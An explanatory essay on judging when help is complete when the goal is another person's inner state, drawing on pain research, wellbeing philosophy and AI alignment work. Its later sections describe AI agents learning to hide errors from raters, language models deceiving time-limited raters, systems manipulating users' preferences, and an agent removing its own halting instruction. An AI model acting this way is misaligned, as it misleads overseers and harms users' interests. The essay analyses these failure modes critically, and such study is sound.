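# Pursuing goals defined over other people's inner states

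## Having another person's relief as a goal

In many jobs, the goal is to change how someone else feels. Nurses ease pain, video services try to keep viewers satisfied, and upset people now ask chatbots to calm them. The person or machine doing the job must decide when it is done without being able to observe the other person's feelings.

The goal "book the flight" avoids this difficulty because a booking leaves a record that anyone can look up. Researchers use such records to test AI agents on airline reservations. In the version that *AppSci-Bench* (2026) adopts, the agent talks with a simulated customer while it reads and writes a reservations database. It passes only if the database ends in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced and the agent has told the customer every fact the case calls for, regardless of whether the customer sounded happy.

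*T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on simulated bookings of flights, hotels, cruises and the like. It compared the agent's actions in each conversation with a reference list, and had a second language model read the whole exchange and rate its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, averaged 4.98 for helpfulness, yet on about half of the tasks none of its three attempts matched the reference. The number of botched bookings is probably smaller, because an agent that serves the customer by a different route also fails to match. The discrepancy is visible only because there is a record of the agent's actions to compare with the rating.

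The goal "make her comfortable" comes with no such record. A person's *inner state* is what she feels or experiences, such as pain, relief, comfort or satisfaction, and nobody else has direct access to it. A *self-report* is what she says about it, in words or on a scale. A *proxy* is anything measurable that a helper uses in place of the inner state, such as a pain score, a thumbs-up, or the fact that she has stopped complaining. A self-report is therefore a proxy too, though often the best one available. A *completion judgment* is the decision that her state is now good enough for the helper to stop.

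### A nurse, a feed and a chatbot

On the night after surgery, a nurse asks a patient to rate their pain from 0 to 10, where 0 is no pain and 10 is the worst imaginable. This *numeric rating scale* is standard on surgical wards because it takes seconds and needs no equipment. The nurse uses the score to guide treatment, then asks again to see whether the treatment has worked. On the ward that *Single-Shot Subcutaneous Lidocaine Infiltration at Closure Is Associated with Reduced Early Pain* describes, nurses recorded a score before giving extra pain relief and asked again 30 minutes after an injection or an hour after a tablet. But the nurse has no established score that means "enough" relief. Hospitals set thresholds, but Baamer, Iqbal and colleagues (2022), in *Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded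 that there is no agreement on how to find the right one, so wards use various arbitrary values.

The second case is a feed whose operator wants viewers to be satisfied. The feed is run by a *recommender system*, a program that picks which posts or videos each person sees and in what order. Typically it gathers some candidate items, predicts from past behaviour how likely the viewer is to click on, finish or share each one, combines these predictions into one score per item, and ranks the items by score. It then logs what the viewer does and learns from that. The operator chooses what goes into the score, and so has to represent satisfaction as a number. This is difficult because, according to The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, time on site is simple to measure, but a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship is hard to infer from how somebody uses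 one app. A feed also has no natural end. It stops when the viewer closes it, so the system never has to judge whether its task is complete.

The last case is a chatbot talking with someone in distress, say after a breakup. It usually has only her typed words to go on, and its habits of reply come partly from *preference training*, which adjusts a model towards responses that people, or a model of people, rate higher. Typically, raters compare two or more replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model often learns to predict those choices, and the developer uses its predictions as the reward when adjusting the chatbot. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well where a rater can see success immediately, as with code that runs or an explanation that is clear. After a breakup, the rater can see that a reply is kind but not how the person is doing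 a week later, and the rater may not be the person in distress.

### Stopping too early and going on too long

A completion judgment can be wrong in two ways. *Early stopping*, usually called undertreatment in medicine, means ending help while the person is still unrelieved. *Overtreatment* means continuing or intensifying help beyond what benefits her. Both can cause harm. *Physiological framework for non-invasive detection and objective nociception activity in communicative patients* notes that too little pain relief can cause harmful stress responses and delay recovery, while too much opioid carries serious side effects and a risk of addiction. It adds that a notable fraction of surgical patients keep using opioids long after leaving hospital.

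Data in *Moving beyond pain scores* (van Boekel, Vissers and colleagues, 2017) suggest that even a well-chosen threshold would not keep both errors rare. At each visit in the days after major surgery, specialist nurses at a Dutch university hospital asked patients to score their pain on moving and to say whether it was acceptable. They also watched whether patients could do what recovery required, such as coughing, breathing deeply or walking to the bathroom. They made 15,394 assessments of 9,082 patients. Patients called the pain unacceptable in about 9% of the observations with a score of 0 to 4. At a score of 7 on the first day, an estimated 47% called the pain acceptable, and an estimated 22% both called it acceptable and could do these activities.

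A nurse who stops treatment at a pain score of 4 will leave some patients in pain they find unacceptable, and one who treats everyone at 7 will press drugs on many who are content without them. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The statistically best cut-off for acceptability was 5, but van Boekel and colleagues judged that it still distinguished acceptable from unacceptable pain too poorly to guide treatment.

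The 47% should be interpreted with care, though, because a patient may accept pain either because it is bearable or because she is afraid of the drug. Baamer and colleagues mention fear of side effects and of addiction among the reasons patients with high scores turn down pain relief. Someone who refuses out of a mistaken fear could still benefit from more treatment, in which case giving her no more would be stopping early, even though she consented.

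The same errors occur in the other two cases. A chatbot can stop too early because it takes a polite "thanks, that helps" as proof of relief, or overtreat by continuing to reassure someone who would be better off asleep or on the phone to a friend. Anderson and colleagues cite a press account of a user whose speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous engagement, with the assistant feeding a sense of progress and urgency while his sleep and eating deteriorated, though one reported case doesn't show how common such spirals are. A feed is more likely to overtreat than to stop too early, since retention targets reward its operator for continued use even where less would be better. How far to lean towards one error or the other depends on how harmful and how probable each is.

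### What a helper has to go on

Four sources of evidence bear on another person's inner state, and each has a characteristic weakness.

The obvious way to find out whether someone feels relief is to ask them, but people know that their answer affects what happens next. In *Exploration of Hospital Inpatients' Use of the Verbal Rating Scale of Pain*, Bosdet, Herron and Williams (2021) interviewed 45 inpatients in London about how they chose between ratings such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Many used the rating to tell the nurse whether they wanted medication. "Severe" is therefore partly a request, and "mild" is hard to interpret when the patient dislikes taking drugs.

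Behaviour is less open to this, since a patient who cannot get out of her chair is not making a request. But the same behaviour can accompany very different states. In van Boekel and colleagues' data, patients moved appropriately in 17% of the observations with pain scores of 8 to 10, so a nurse who only watched would have thought them comfortable. The problem is worse for a feed, because nearly all of its evidence is behaviour. A person can watch for two hours out of delight, or out of habit and with some self-disgust, and the log will look much the same.

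Pulse, blood pressure and other bodily signs react to pain, but also to many other things. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* calls changes in heart rate and blood pressure nonspecific and poorly sensitive as indicators of pain, and advises clinicians to consider other causes, such as fever, blood loss or emotional distress. According to *The Impact of Palliative Care on Mitigating Pain and Its Associated Effects*, a patient whose vital signs are steady may still be in pain, and staff should treat a change in them only as a reason to look further.

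The remaining option is to wait for a *delayed outcome*, a report or behaviour collected days, weeks or longer after the help. It comes closer to what most helpers care about, but people change for many reasons in the meantime, and most of them recover from most things. Psychological debriefing, in which people talk over a traumatic event soon afterwards in the hope of preventing post-traumatic stress disorder, shows how misleading delayed outcomes can be. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of research on work-related trauma, found particularly large effects in the studies without a control group. It excluded those studies because they could not separate the effect of debriefing from natural recovery. The remaining controlled studies gave no consistent evidence of a benefit.

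Even with a control group, whether help seems to have worked can depend on when the results are measured. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a delinquency-prevention experiment that began in Massachusetts in 1939, assigned one boy of each matched pair by coin toss to a counsellor, who took him on trips, tutored him and visited his home for an average of five and a half years. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no measurable effect on offending. Thirty years after the programme ended, the criminologist Joan McCord found that the boys with counsellors were more likely than the others to show symptoms of alcoholism and signs of mental illness, and to have died before 35. Her finding came too late to help any counsellor decide when to stop.

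### Better now, satisfied, or better off later

"Relief" can refer to at least three goals, which are easy to confuse. A helper might want the person to feel better now, to be satisfied with the help, or to be better off later.

Patients can be satisfied with their pain treatment after surgery even when it brings limited relief. In *Adults' experiences of perioperative opioid use*, patients gave their pain treatment a median satisfaction of 9 out of 10, yet 39% reported that it had taken away half of their pain or less, and 20% said they had wanted more treatment. A hospital that looked only at the satisfaction figure would conclude that there was nothing left to do. *Patients’ satisfaction with post-operative pain management in Ayder Comprehensive Specialized Hospital, Ethiopia* found that about 90% of patients were moderately to completely satisfied, although more than three quarters had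 moderate or severe pain a day after surgery. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between patients in more pain and those in less.

Patients in severe pain can still report high satisfaction with their care. Researchers call this the "severe pain-high satisfaction paradox" and have no settled explanation for it. *Quality of postoperative pain management in Ethiopia* considers whether patients are grateful for kind staff, or see pain after an operation as normal and so don't blame anyone for it. The researchers doubt that kindness explains their own results, since patients they interviewed complained of a lack of empathy. They also found that satisfaction fell with time spent in severe pain and rose with perceived relief, so it is related to what patients feel but is a poor measure of it.

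The patient's later outcome can also differ from how she feels at the time. She might be comfortable and satisfied tonight and still be taking opioids long after she goes home. Conversely, getting out of bed on the first morning hurts, and she may resent the nurse who insists on it, but it speeds her recovery.

Researchers must therefore measure the three separately to know which they have achieved. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people straight after a conversation how satisfied they were with it and, in a separate question, how positive or negative they felt. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) followed up with its participants after seven days. Preference training usually uses only something like the satisfaction rating.

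### What would count as done

Which of these is the right target depends partly on what one thinks is good for a person, which philosophers have long disagreed about. They use *wellbeing* to mean what is ultimately good for someone, as opposed to useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into hedonist, desire-based and objective-list accounts, and the helper would stop at a different point under each.

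For a hedonist, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The nurse is done when she can do nothing more to improve that balance, counting next month's pain as well as tonight's. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, and take this to show that something besides experience matters to them. The same objection applies if the chatbot consoles the user with a falsehood ("he'll be back") and she never finds out or suffers for it, because a simple hedonist would not object to the lie.

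On a desire-based account, the helper's goal is met when the person has what she wants. If a patient rates her pain at 7 and declines another dose, the helper has nothing more to do, whatever the protocol requires. Derek Parfit's case of the addictive drug is an objection to this account. The drug gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning, and it is always available for free. If fulfilling more desires makes a life better, then becoming addicted is an improvement, which is hard to believe. By the same reasoning, an online feed that creates a habit and then satisfies it would count as good for its users. Defenders reply that desires about one's life as a whole should take priority, so a wish not to be an addict outranks the morning's craving.

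Objective-list theories hold that things such as friendship or knowledge are good for people in a way that neither pleasure nor desire fully explains. The chatbot's user may be calm and want nothing further, but on this view the job could still be unfinished because she has stopped seeing her friends. Critics find this élitist because it means telling people what is good for them even if they neither enjoy it nor want it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which such goods count only when the person enjoys or wants them.

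Desire-based accounts owe much of their influence to the difficulty of measuring pleasure and pain, which are inside people's heads. Welfare economists turned instead to preferences, which they could infer from choices. Recommender systems and preference training make the same substitution for the same reason, and Parfit's objection applies to them too, since a system that learns from choices can also shape those choices. The choice of account may hardly matter on the first night after surgery, because a patient in severe pain is badly off on all three. But the accounts could lead to three different conclusions about the welfare of someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening since her breakup and feels better each time.

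## What theory says about when to stop

In the simplest theory of when to stop, the other person is either relieved or not, and the helper can't see which. She is more likely to show signs of relief if she is relieved, but she may show them even if she isn't. The helper therefore has to estimate the probability, p, that she is relieved, and decide whether p is high enough to stop.

That depends on how bad each error would be. Let C_early be the cost of stopping while she is unrelieved, and C_over the cost of continuing when she is already relieved. A helper who stops is wrong with probability 1 − p, so stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_early. Continuing has an expected cost of p × C_over. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

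p > C_early / (C_early + C_over)

The stopping threshold depends only on how bad undertreatment is relative to overtreatment. If undertreatment is five times as bad, the helper should stop once p exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. If the next dose is dangerous and the remaining pain is slight, overtreatment might be five times as bad instead. The threshold is then 1/6, so the helper should stop even when the patient is probably still in some pain.

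### From "I feel better" to a decision

Suppose a nurse has given 1,000 patients a dose that relieves 60% of them (all numbers here are invented). Stopping early counts as a loss of 5, and overtreatment as a loss of 1. When the nurse asks, 90% of the relieved patients say "I feel better", but so do 40% of the unrelieved, perhaps to be polite or to avoid another injection.

| What the nurse has learned | Relieved patients | Unrelieved patients | Probability of relief |
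|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
| The patient says "I feel better" | 540 | 160 | 0.77 |
| She says it and can walk to the bathroom | 432 | 48 | 0.90 |
| She says it but cannot manage the walk | 108 | 112 | 0.49 |

The patient's words raise the probability to 0.77, which is below 0.83, so the nurse should not stop on the words alone. A different kind of sign, such as whether the patient can walk to the bathroom, can raise it enough. The table is based on two assumptions. The first is that 80% of relieved patients and 30% of unrelieved ones can make the walk. The second is that the two signs are independent, meaning that among patients in the same state, those who say they feel better are no more likely to manage the walk than those who don't. A patient who shows both signs is relieved with probability 0.90, which is above 0.83, so the nurse can stop.

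Asking the same question again adds no evidence, because a patient who said "I feel better" out of politeness will say it again for the same reason. The second answer still leaves 540 relieved and 160 unrelieved patients. A nurse who treated it as independent evidence would calculate a 0.88 probability of relief and stop too soon. A chatbot that ends every reply with "does that help?" could make the same mistake.

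Silence is normally some evidence of relief, because people in pain complain more. But if a treatment makes patients who are still in pain as quiet as those who are relieved, as sedation can, then silence is equally likely in both groups, so the probability stays at 0.60.

The nurse must also decide whether a check is worth the trouble. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) proves a general rule that a language model should take another step of reasoning only when continuing is worth more than stopping now. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) applies the idea to robots that learn what someone wants by asking her questions. The robot should stop asking once every remaining question would burden her more than its answer would help the robot.

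In the example, stopping wrongly counts as a loss of 5 and needless treatment as a loss of 1. A nurse who has only the patient's words does best to continue treatment, with an expected loss of 0.77. With the walking test, she would stop wrongly for 48 of the 700 patients who say they feel better and continue needlessly for 108, which lowers the expected loss to (48 × 5 + 108 × 1) / 700, or 0.50. The test is worth doing if the burden of getting a patient out of bed, measured on the same scale, is less than the difference of 0.27.

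The numbers for this calculation are hard to get. Measuring how many unrelieved patients say they feel better, here 40%, requires knowing which patients are unrelieved, and there is no error-free way to establish that. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the dose relieved only 30% of patients, the probability of relief after the same "I feel better" would be 0.49. Relief also comes in degrees, so a fuller version would weigh how much pain remains.

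### Why some agents never stop checking

Once a patient has passed a second test as informative as the walk, the probability is 0.96. One more such test is pointless because it couldn't change the nurse's decision. Even if the patient failed it, the probability would fall only to 0.87, which is still above the threshold.

An agent that checks in order to be certain has no such stopping point. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent has apparently made them, it still gains more from becoming surer that there are ten than from doing nothing. So it keeps checking, and acquires more and more resources to check with.

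In the stopping rule, this agent's C_over is zero because it loses nothing by continuing. Its threshold is therefore C_early / C_early, which is 1, and no finite amount of fallible evidence will raise a probability of 0.6 to exactly 1.

Asking for 95% certainty instead is an easy fix for a program that simply halts at 95%. It's less secure for an agent that can change its own program and still wants the paperclips as much as ever, because that agent has a reason to remove the halting instruction before it takes effect.

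Endless checking is a more immediate problem for a helper caring for a person than Bostrom's example suggests, because the checks can disturb the person. Counting paperclips all night does not disturb them, but waking a patient every ten minutes to ask whether she is comfortable will soon make her uncomfortable.

People mostly avoid this trap because effort takes time and energy, and they have other things to do. They look for a good enough outcome and stop when they have it, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. This works only if a good enough outcome is achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models an agent whose behavior depends on whether it has met its target, and finds that its exploration never settles if the target is too high. A nurse aiming for a score of 0 would be in the same position if no available drug could bring the patient's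 score below 3. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the decision to terminate as one way an agent allocates limited resources, and lists calling in a human supervisor as another, which for the nurse could mean calling the doctor.

Engineers can also build the limits into the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses limits on how hard a system optimises, how certain it is and how far ahead it plans. According to the paper, a general restriction on optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would make the system worse at everything.

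*Quantilisation* is a more selective way to optimise less hard. The agent picks at random among the good-enough actions in a set that people trust, instead of searching for the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a determined search might turn up the rotten one. The difficulty is deciding what goes in the trusted set. For pain relief, it could be what experienced nurses ordinarily do, which would keep the agent away from bizarre treatments but would also preserve the nurses' mistakes.

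A short planning horizon has a different drawback. The Google DeepMind report describes training in which a system learns nothing from outcomes beyond a fixed time limit, which removes the incentive for elaborate schemes to raise its reward later. But if the system is helping a patient and its horizon ends tonight, it will never learn from how the patient is next week, which may be the most important outcome.

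These limits all affect how long or how hard the machine tries. If it has the wrong idea of relief, it will still pursue the wrong thing, but for less time or with less effort.

### The Hibbard–Yudkowsky dispute

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early proposal for machines whose basic goal would depend on people's inner states. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into far more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

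Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, attacked the idea on a mailing list in 2003. He wrote that such a machine would meet its goal by giving people "euphoride", an imagined happiness drug, or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this described a crude reflex that had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its behaviour and learn to associate happiness with things like family, friends, freedom and useful work, and unhappiness with things like loneliness and addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

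Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that asked whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard called this contradictory in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He also complained in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea Hibbard had already revised. In the 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what happiness was, and would correct itself using the agreement of the people it currently recognised.

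In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that the difficulty is getting a machine to draw the line between "smile" and "not a smile" where its designers would, not telling two pictures apart, which is easy. Suppose the training data consist of photographs of smiles on one side, and of frowns, cats and boats on the other. A concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces fits those data exactly as well as one that excludes them, and so do countless others. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. Which concept the machine learns depends on how it generalises as well as on the examples.

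He didn't think the 2004 revision helped, because a machine that needed agreement could manufacture things that agreed with it. He didn't think a perfect smile detector would help either, because a weak machine can only get smiles by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into a permanent smile.

Hibbard was right that a very capable machine could tell a smiley from a face, but that does not fix the proposal, because a machine can know what people meant and still pursue something else. *Superintelligence 12* describes Bostrom's version of the point, in which an AI told to make people smile may fully understand that they wanted to be happy but still have smiles as its goal. A chatbot whose reward is a thumbs-up is in a similar position, however well it understands distress.

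*The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a mistake Hibbard found in his own idea. By then he was asking machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he realized that a machine would get the most reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face objection was wrong, but said that his admission had made it moot.

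The two errors call for different remedies. A better measure would help in the smiley-face case, where the machine's measure of happiness goes up while nobody is any happier. In the case Hibbard conceded, the satisfaction is real, and even a perfect measure of it would record a success. This case is much closer to Yudkowsky's "euphoride" of 2003 than to the smiley faces, so Hibbard arguably gave up more of the argument than the word "moot" suggests.

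### What the goal refers to

Yudkowsky complained that examples do not pin down what people mean by happiness. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks it is unclear even what pinning it down would involve. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) treats a human as an ideal reasoner who has a model of the world and acts to maximise her expected utility. What she values depends mostly on *latent variables*, things she infers and cannot perceive directly, such as whether a smiling person is happy. She wants other people to be happy and not just look happy, though she may never find out whether they are.

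If a machine meant to help her adopts her model of the world, it also adopts her mistakes. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may not include the things she cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in the machine's model, correspond to the variables in her model, and what it would mean for them to correspond.

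One symptom is that a machine satisfies people's estimates of what they value instead of what they actually value. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world lower if the pictures show a massacre, but miss massacres that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people want massacres kept out of the news. A care home that relied on relatives' ratings could similarly learn to keep distress out of visiting hours. The follow-up post *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* adds that even a perfect model of human judgment would not remove this danger, because a search for options that look good to people will find ones that look better than they are.

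The most forceful objection in the comments was that a sufficiently intelligent machine will understand English. The commenter argued that if it can discuss human happiness with people until they agree on what the word covers, it has found the right variable, and making it care is a separate "motivation problem". Wentworth replied that a concept somewhere inside the machine is no use until people can aim a training signal at it. If an AI were rewarded each time he pushed a button, and he promised to push it in return for a fusion generator design, the AI might understand exactly what he wanted and still hand over a design whose dangers he would notice only after pushing.

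Language models have since strengthened the first half of the objection. A later commenter pointed out that a model asked to pass the butter does so without any mathematical account of what "butter" refers to. This matters a good deal for relief, because a chatbot can understand the question "is she still in pain?" and the patient's pain, unlike a ghost, certainly exists. But both parties can see butter, so someone would notice and correct a mistake. A rater reading a transcript may have no idea that the user went to bed as miserable as before.

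Other readers questioned the set-up. One reviewer called the problem important but not very novel, and said Wentworth had neglected that people learn. Someone who changes her mind about how the world works doesn't usually stop having values, so her values can't depend on a single fixed model. Another commenter doubted that people have one true set of values for a machine to find, and would accept a machine that models people reasonably and satisfies the values in that model. These objections weaken the claim that the machine must either share a person's errors or lose track of what she cares about, but they do less to solve the practical problem of training on feedback from people who can't see the outcome.

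### Raters who see only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what preference training does in that situation. In their model, a rater compares two sequences of events but sees only part of each. She forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, and works out how good each sequence was on average under that belief. She tends to choose the one she thinks is better, and the bigger the gap, the more reliably she chooses it. The training method wrongly assumes that she saw everything.

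With unlimited comparisons, the trained system maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues proved that if no behaviour is both the best-looking and truly the best, the system must show at least one of two faults compared with the truly best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better partly by making the rater overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, it makes her underestimate it less, but achieves less in the process.

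The proof relies on the fact that how good a behaviour looks, minus how good it is, equals the rater's overestimate minus her underestimate. This difference is larger for the trained behaviour than for the truly best behaviour, because the trained behaviour looks better and is worse. The rater must therefore overestimate the trained behaviour more, or underestimate it less.

Lang and colleagues give two examples in which an AI agent installs software and a rater reads its log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages. If the rater rarely suspects suppression when she sees no message, training teaches the agent to hide failed installations. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious rater may think the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student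 who spends his whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Both faults can occur in emotional support. A chatbot could inflate its results by telling a user how much calmer she sounds, or overjustify by spending the conversation on displays of concern when she needed a short answer and some sleep. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models learned to deceive raters who had little time or information.

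Some of the theorem's assumptions don't hold in these cases. It requires that the same situation always produce the same observation, but a person might report the same pain as a 4 at noon and a 6 at midnight. The mathematical set-up also lets the agent see everything that the rater can't, whereas a chatbot doesn't know how its user really feels either. This second difference is probably less serious, because the subtraction works just as well for an agent that sees no more than the rater. Such an agent could learn that certain phrases earn approval without ever knowing whether anyone felt better.

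The rater in this model does not know how the agent behaves in general. If she did, and reasoned perfectly, she could allow for the agent's habits, and there would be no gap between how good the agent looks and how good it is. Similarly, in the example of the silent patients, a nurse who knows that the drug keeps everyone quiet won't infer anything from their silence.

Lang and colleagues show that developers can't always correct for what raters miss, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of a rater's beliefs. If two outcomes always look the same to a rater, her choices reveal only the average value she puts on them, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For example, if raters can't tell a comfortable patient from a sedated one, no number of their ratings will show how much worse they think sedation is.

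In other cases her choices contain enough information, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated raters in four versions of the software examples. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four, and the corrected method found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. These were toy problems in which the rater's beliefs were known exactly, and nobody has such a description of what a real rater believes about a stranger's feelings.

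### When the help changes the person

The rater in that model also has fixed standards. Real people's standards change, and the help itself may change them, which Hibbard had overlooked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In a standard model of a decision-maker, a single reward function scores every action. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's current cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

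Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it also makes him like them, so each later one scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because by then the gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement have this kind of objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

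They prove a more general result, which formalizes Hibbard's admission, under fairly strict conditions. The person has two possible sets of standards, the system's actions have predictable effects, and any change to her standards is irreversible. Under these conditions, a system that looks far enough ahead will always change her if her long-run average satisfaction by the new standards can be higher than it could ever be if she kept the old ones.

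Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably prevent manipulation. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and disappoints the user later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Planning further ahead makes some kinds of manipulation possible or worthwhile, but it also lets the system take into account the long-term drawbacks of others.

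If a person's present reactions are a poor guide, a developer might use their original wishes instead. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants at the outset, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A developer could also let the person judge at the end, which Carroll and colleagues compare to standard preference training, where people rate replies after reading them. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

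The same difficulty affects the costs in the stopping rule. Someone who turns to a chatbot to get over a breakup may at first regard months of nightly conversations as overtreatment, but after those months think that ending them would be stopping too early. She would then apply C_early where she once applied C_over, and the help itself may have caused the change.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including ones that ignore the future, forbid any influence, or treat one version of the person as the right judge. Each either permits influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be of much use. Under one of the two objectives they designed, a system is acceptable only if every version of the person that could come about would consider it at least as good as having no system. This rules out converting Bob, but in his case and others it also rules out everything except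 doing nothing. That would defeat the purpose of a therapy chatbot, which is meant to influence people.

Their examples are deliberately simple. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real users. The analysis also assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible standards and how they change. This assumption strengthens the conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

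Another assumption is harder to meet in practice. Their definition of influence and both of their objectives require a comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A clinical trial can estimate this for groups of people by giving some of them no treatment. A chatbot talking to one user has no such comparison. Even if she is happier than she was in the spring, it cannot determine whether it helped her, changed what she wants, or had no effect on her recovery.

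## How reliable people's reports of their own states are

A helper looking after one person cannot find out how she would have felt without help, but it can ask her how she feels now. There are two well-developed views on how far to trust her answer. One is that she is the final authority on her own state. The other is that people are often wrong about what they feel and what they felt in the past, so her answer is evidence like any other.

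### The person as the authority

In 1968 Margo McCaffery, an American nurse who specialised in pain, defined it as "whatever the experiencing person says it is". ONS Voice, a publication of the Oncology Nursing Society, calls her words a touchstone for clinicians. Djordjevic (2023) writes in *Pain cannot (just) be whatever the person says* that McCaffery was responding to the persistent undertreatment of pain. A nurse who follows her definition can't withhold relief just because the patient doesn't look in pain.

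Rosàs Tosas (2021), in *The downgrading of pain sufferers’ credibility*, cites decades of studies in which many patients felt that clinicians dismissed their pain and so denied them proper care. Some ethicists call this "epistemic injustice", meaning that clinicians gave the patients' word less weight than it deserved. But Djordjevic notes that undertreatment has persisted even though McCaffery's definition has become dogma.

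The International Association for the Study of Pain is more cautious, and says only that a person's report of pain "should be respected". Since 2020 it has defined pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. The second part of the definition covers people who hurt but have no visible injury. According to *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), the task force that worded the definition first wrote in its notes that a report "should be accepted as such and respected". It dropped "accepted as such" after public comments, some of which raised the possibility that people misrepresent pain for gain.

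Some clinicians still treat this as a duty to believe what patients report. *The Patient-Centered Approach in Rheumatologic Painful Diseases* cites the new definition and tells clinicians not to disbelieve a report even when it seems to contradict their expectations.

The task force also consulted the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, who objected that the older definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is. The authority view is more plausible once we separate the two. Pain is an experience, and a patient's report doesn't determine whether she is having it, but her report may be better evidence than anyone else has.

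### How people get their own minds wrong

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against trusting introspection. People readily explain why they liked someone or chose one product over another. In the experiments the two reviewed, those explanations were often wrong, and outsiders given only a short description of the situation could be just as accurate. The two concluded that people mostly infer such explanations from general beliefs about what causes what.

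This is a good reason to doubt a user who says "talking to the chatbot calmed me down", because that is a claim about a cause. It is a much weaker reason to doubt one who says "I'm calm". Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more about their own sensations and emotions than observers do.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) doubts reports such as "I'm calm". He argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make gross mistakes about their current experiences, even when they reflect carefully. When his wife says he seems angry about doing the dishes again, he looks for the anger and sincerely fails to find it, but he is usually wrong. She can tell his mood from his face more accurately than he can by introspection.

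He also reports that most people he asks think they see a fairly wide area sharply at any one moment, but after some exercises in attending to the rest of their visual field, most decide that the sharp area is tiny. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers spent a week on whether thinking has a distinctive feel beyond images and emotions. Seventeen said yes and eight said no. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were badly wrong about their own experience of thinking.

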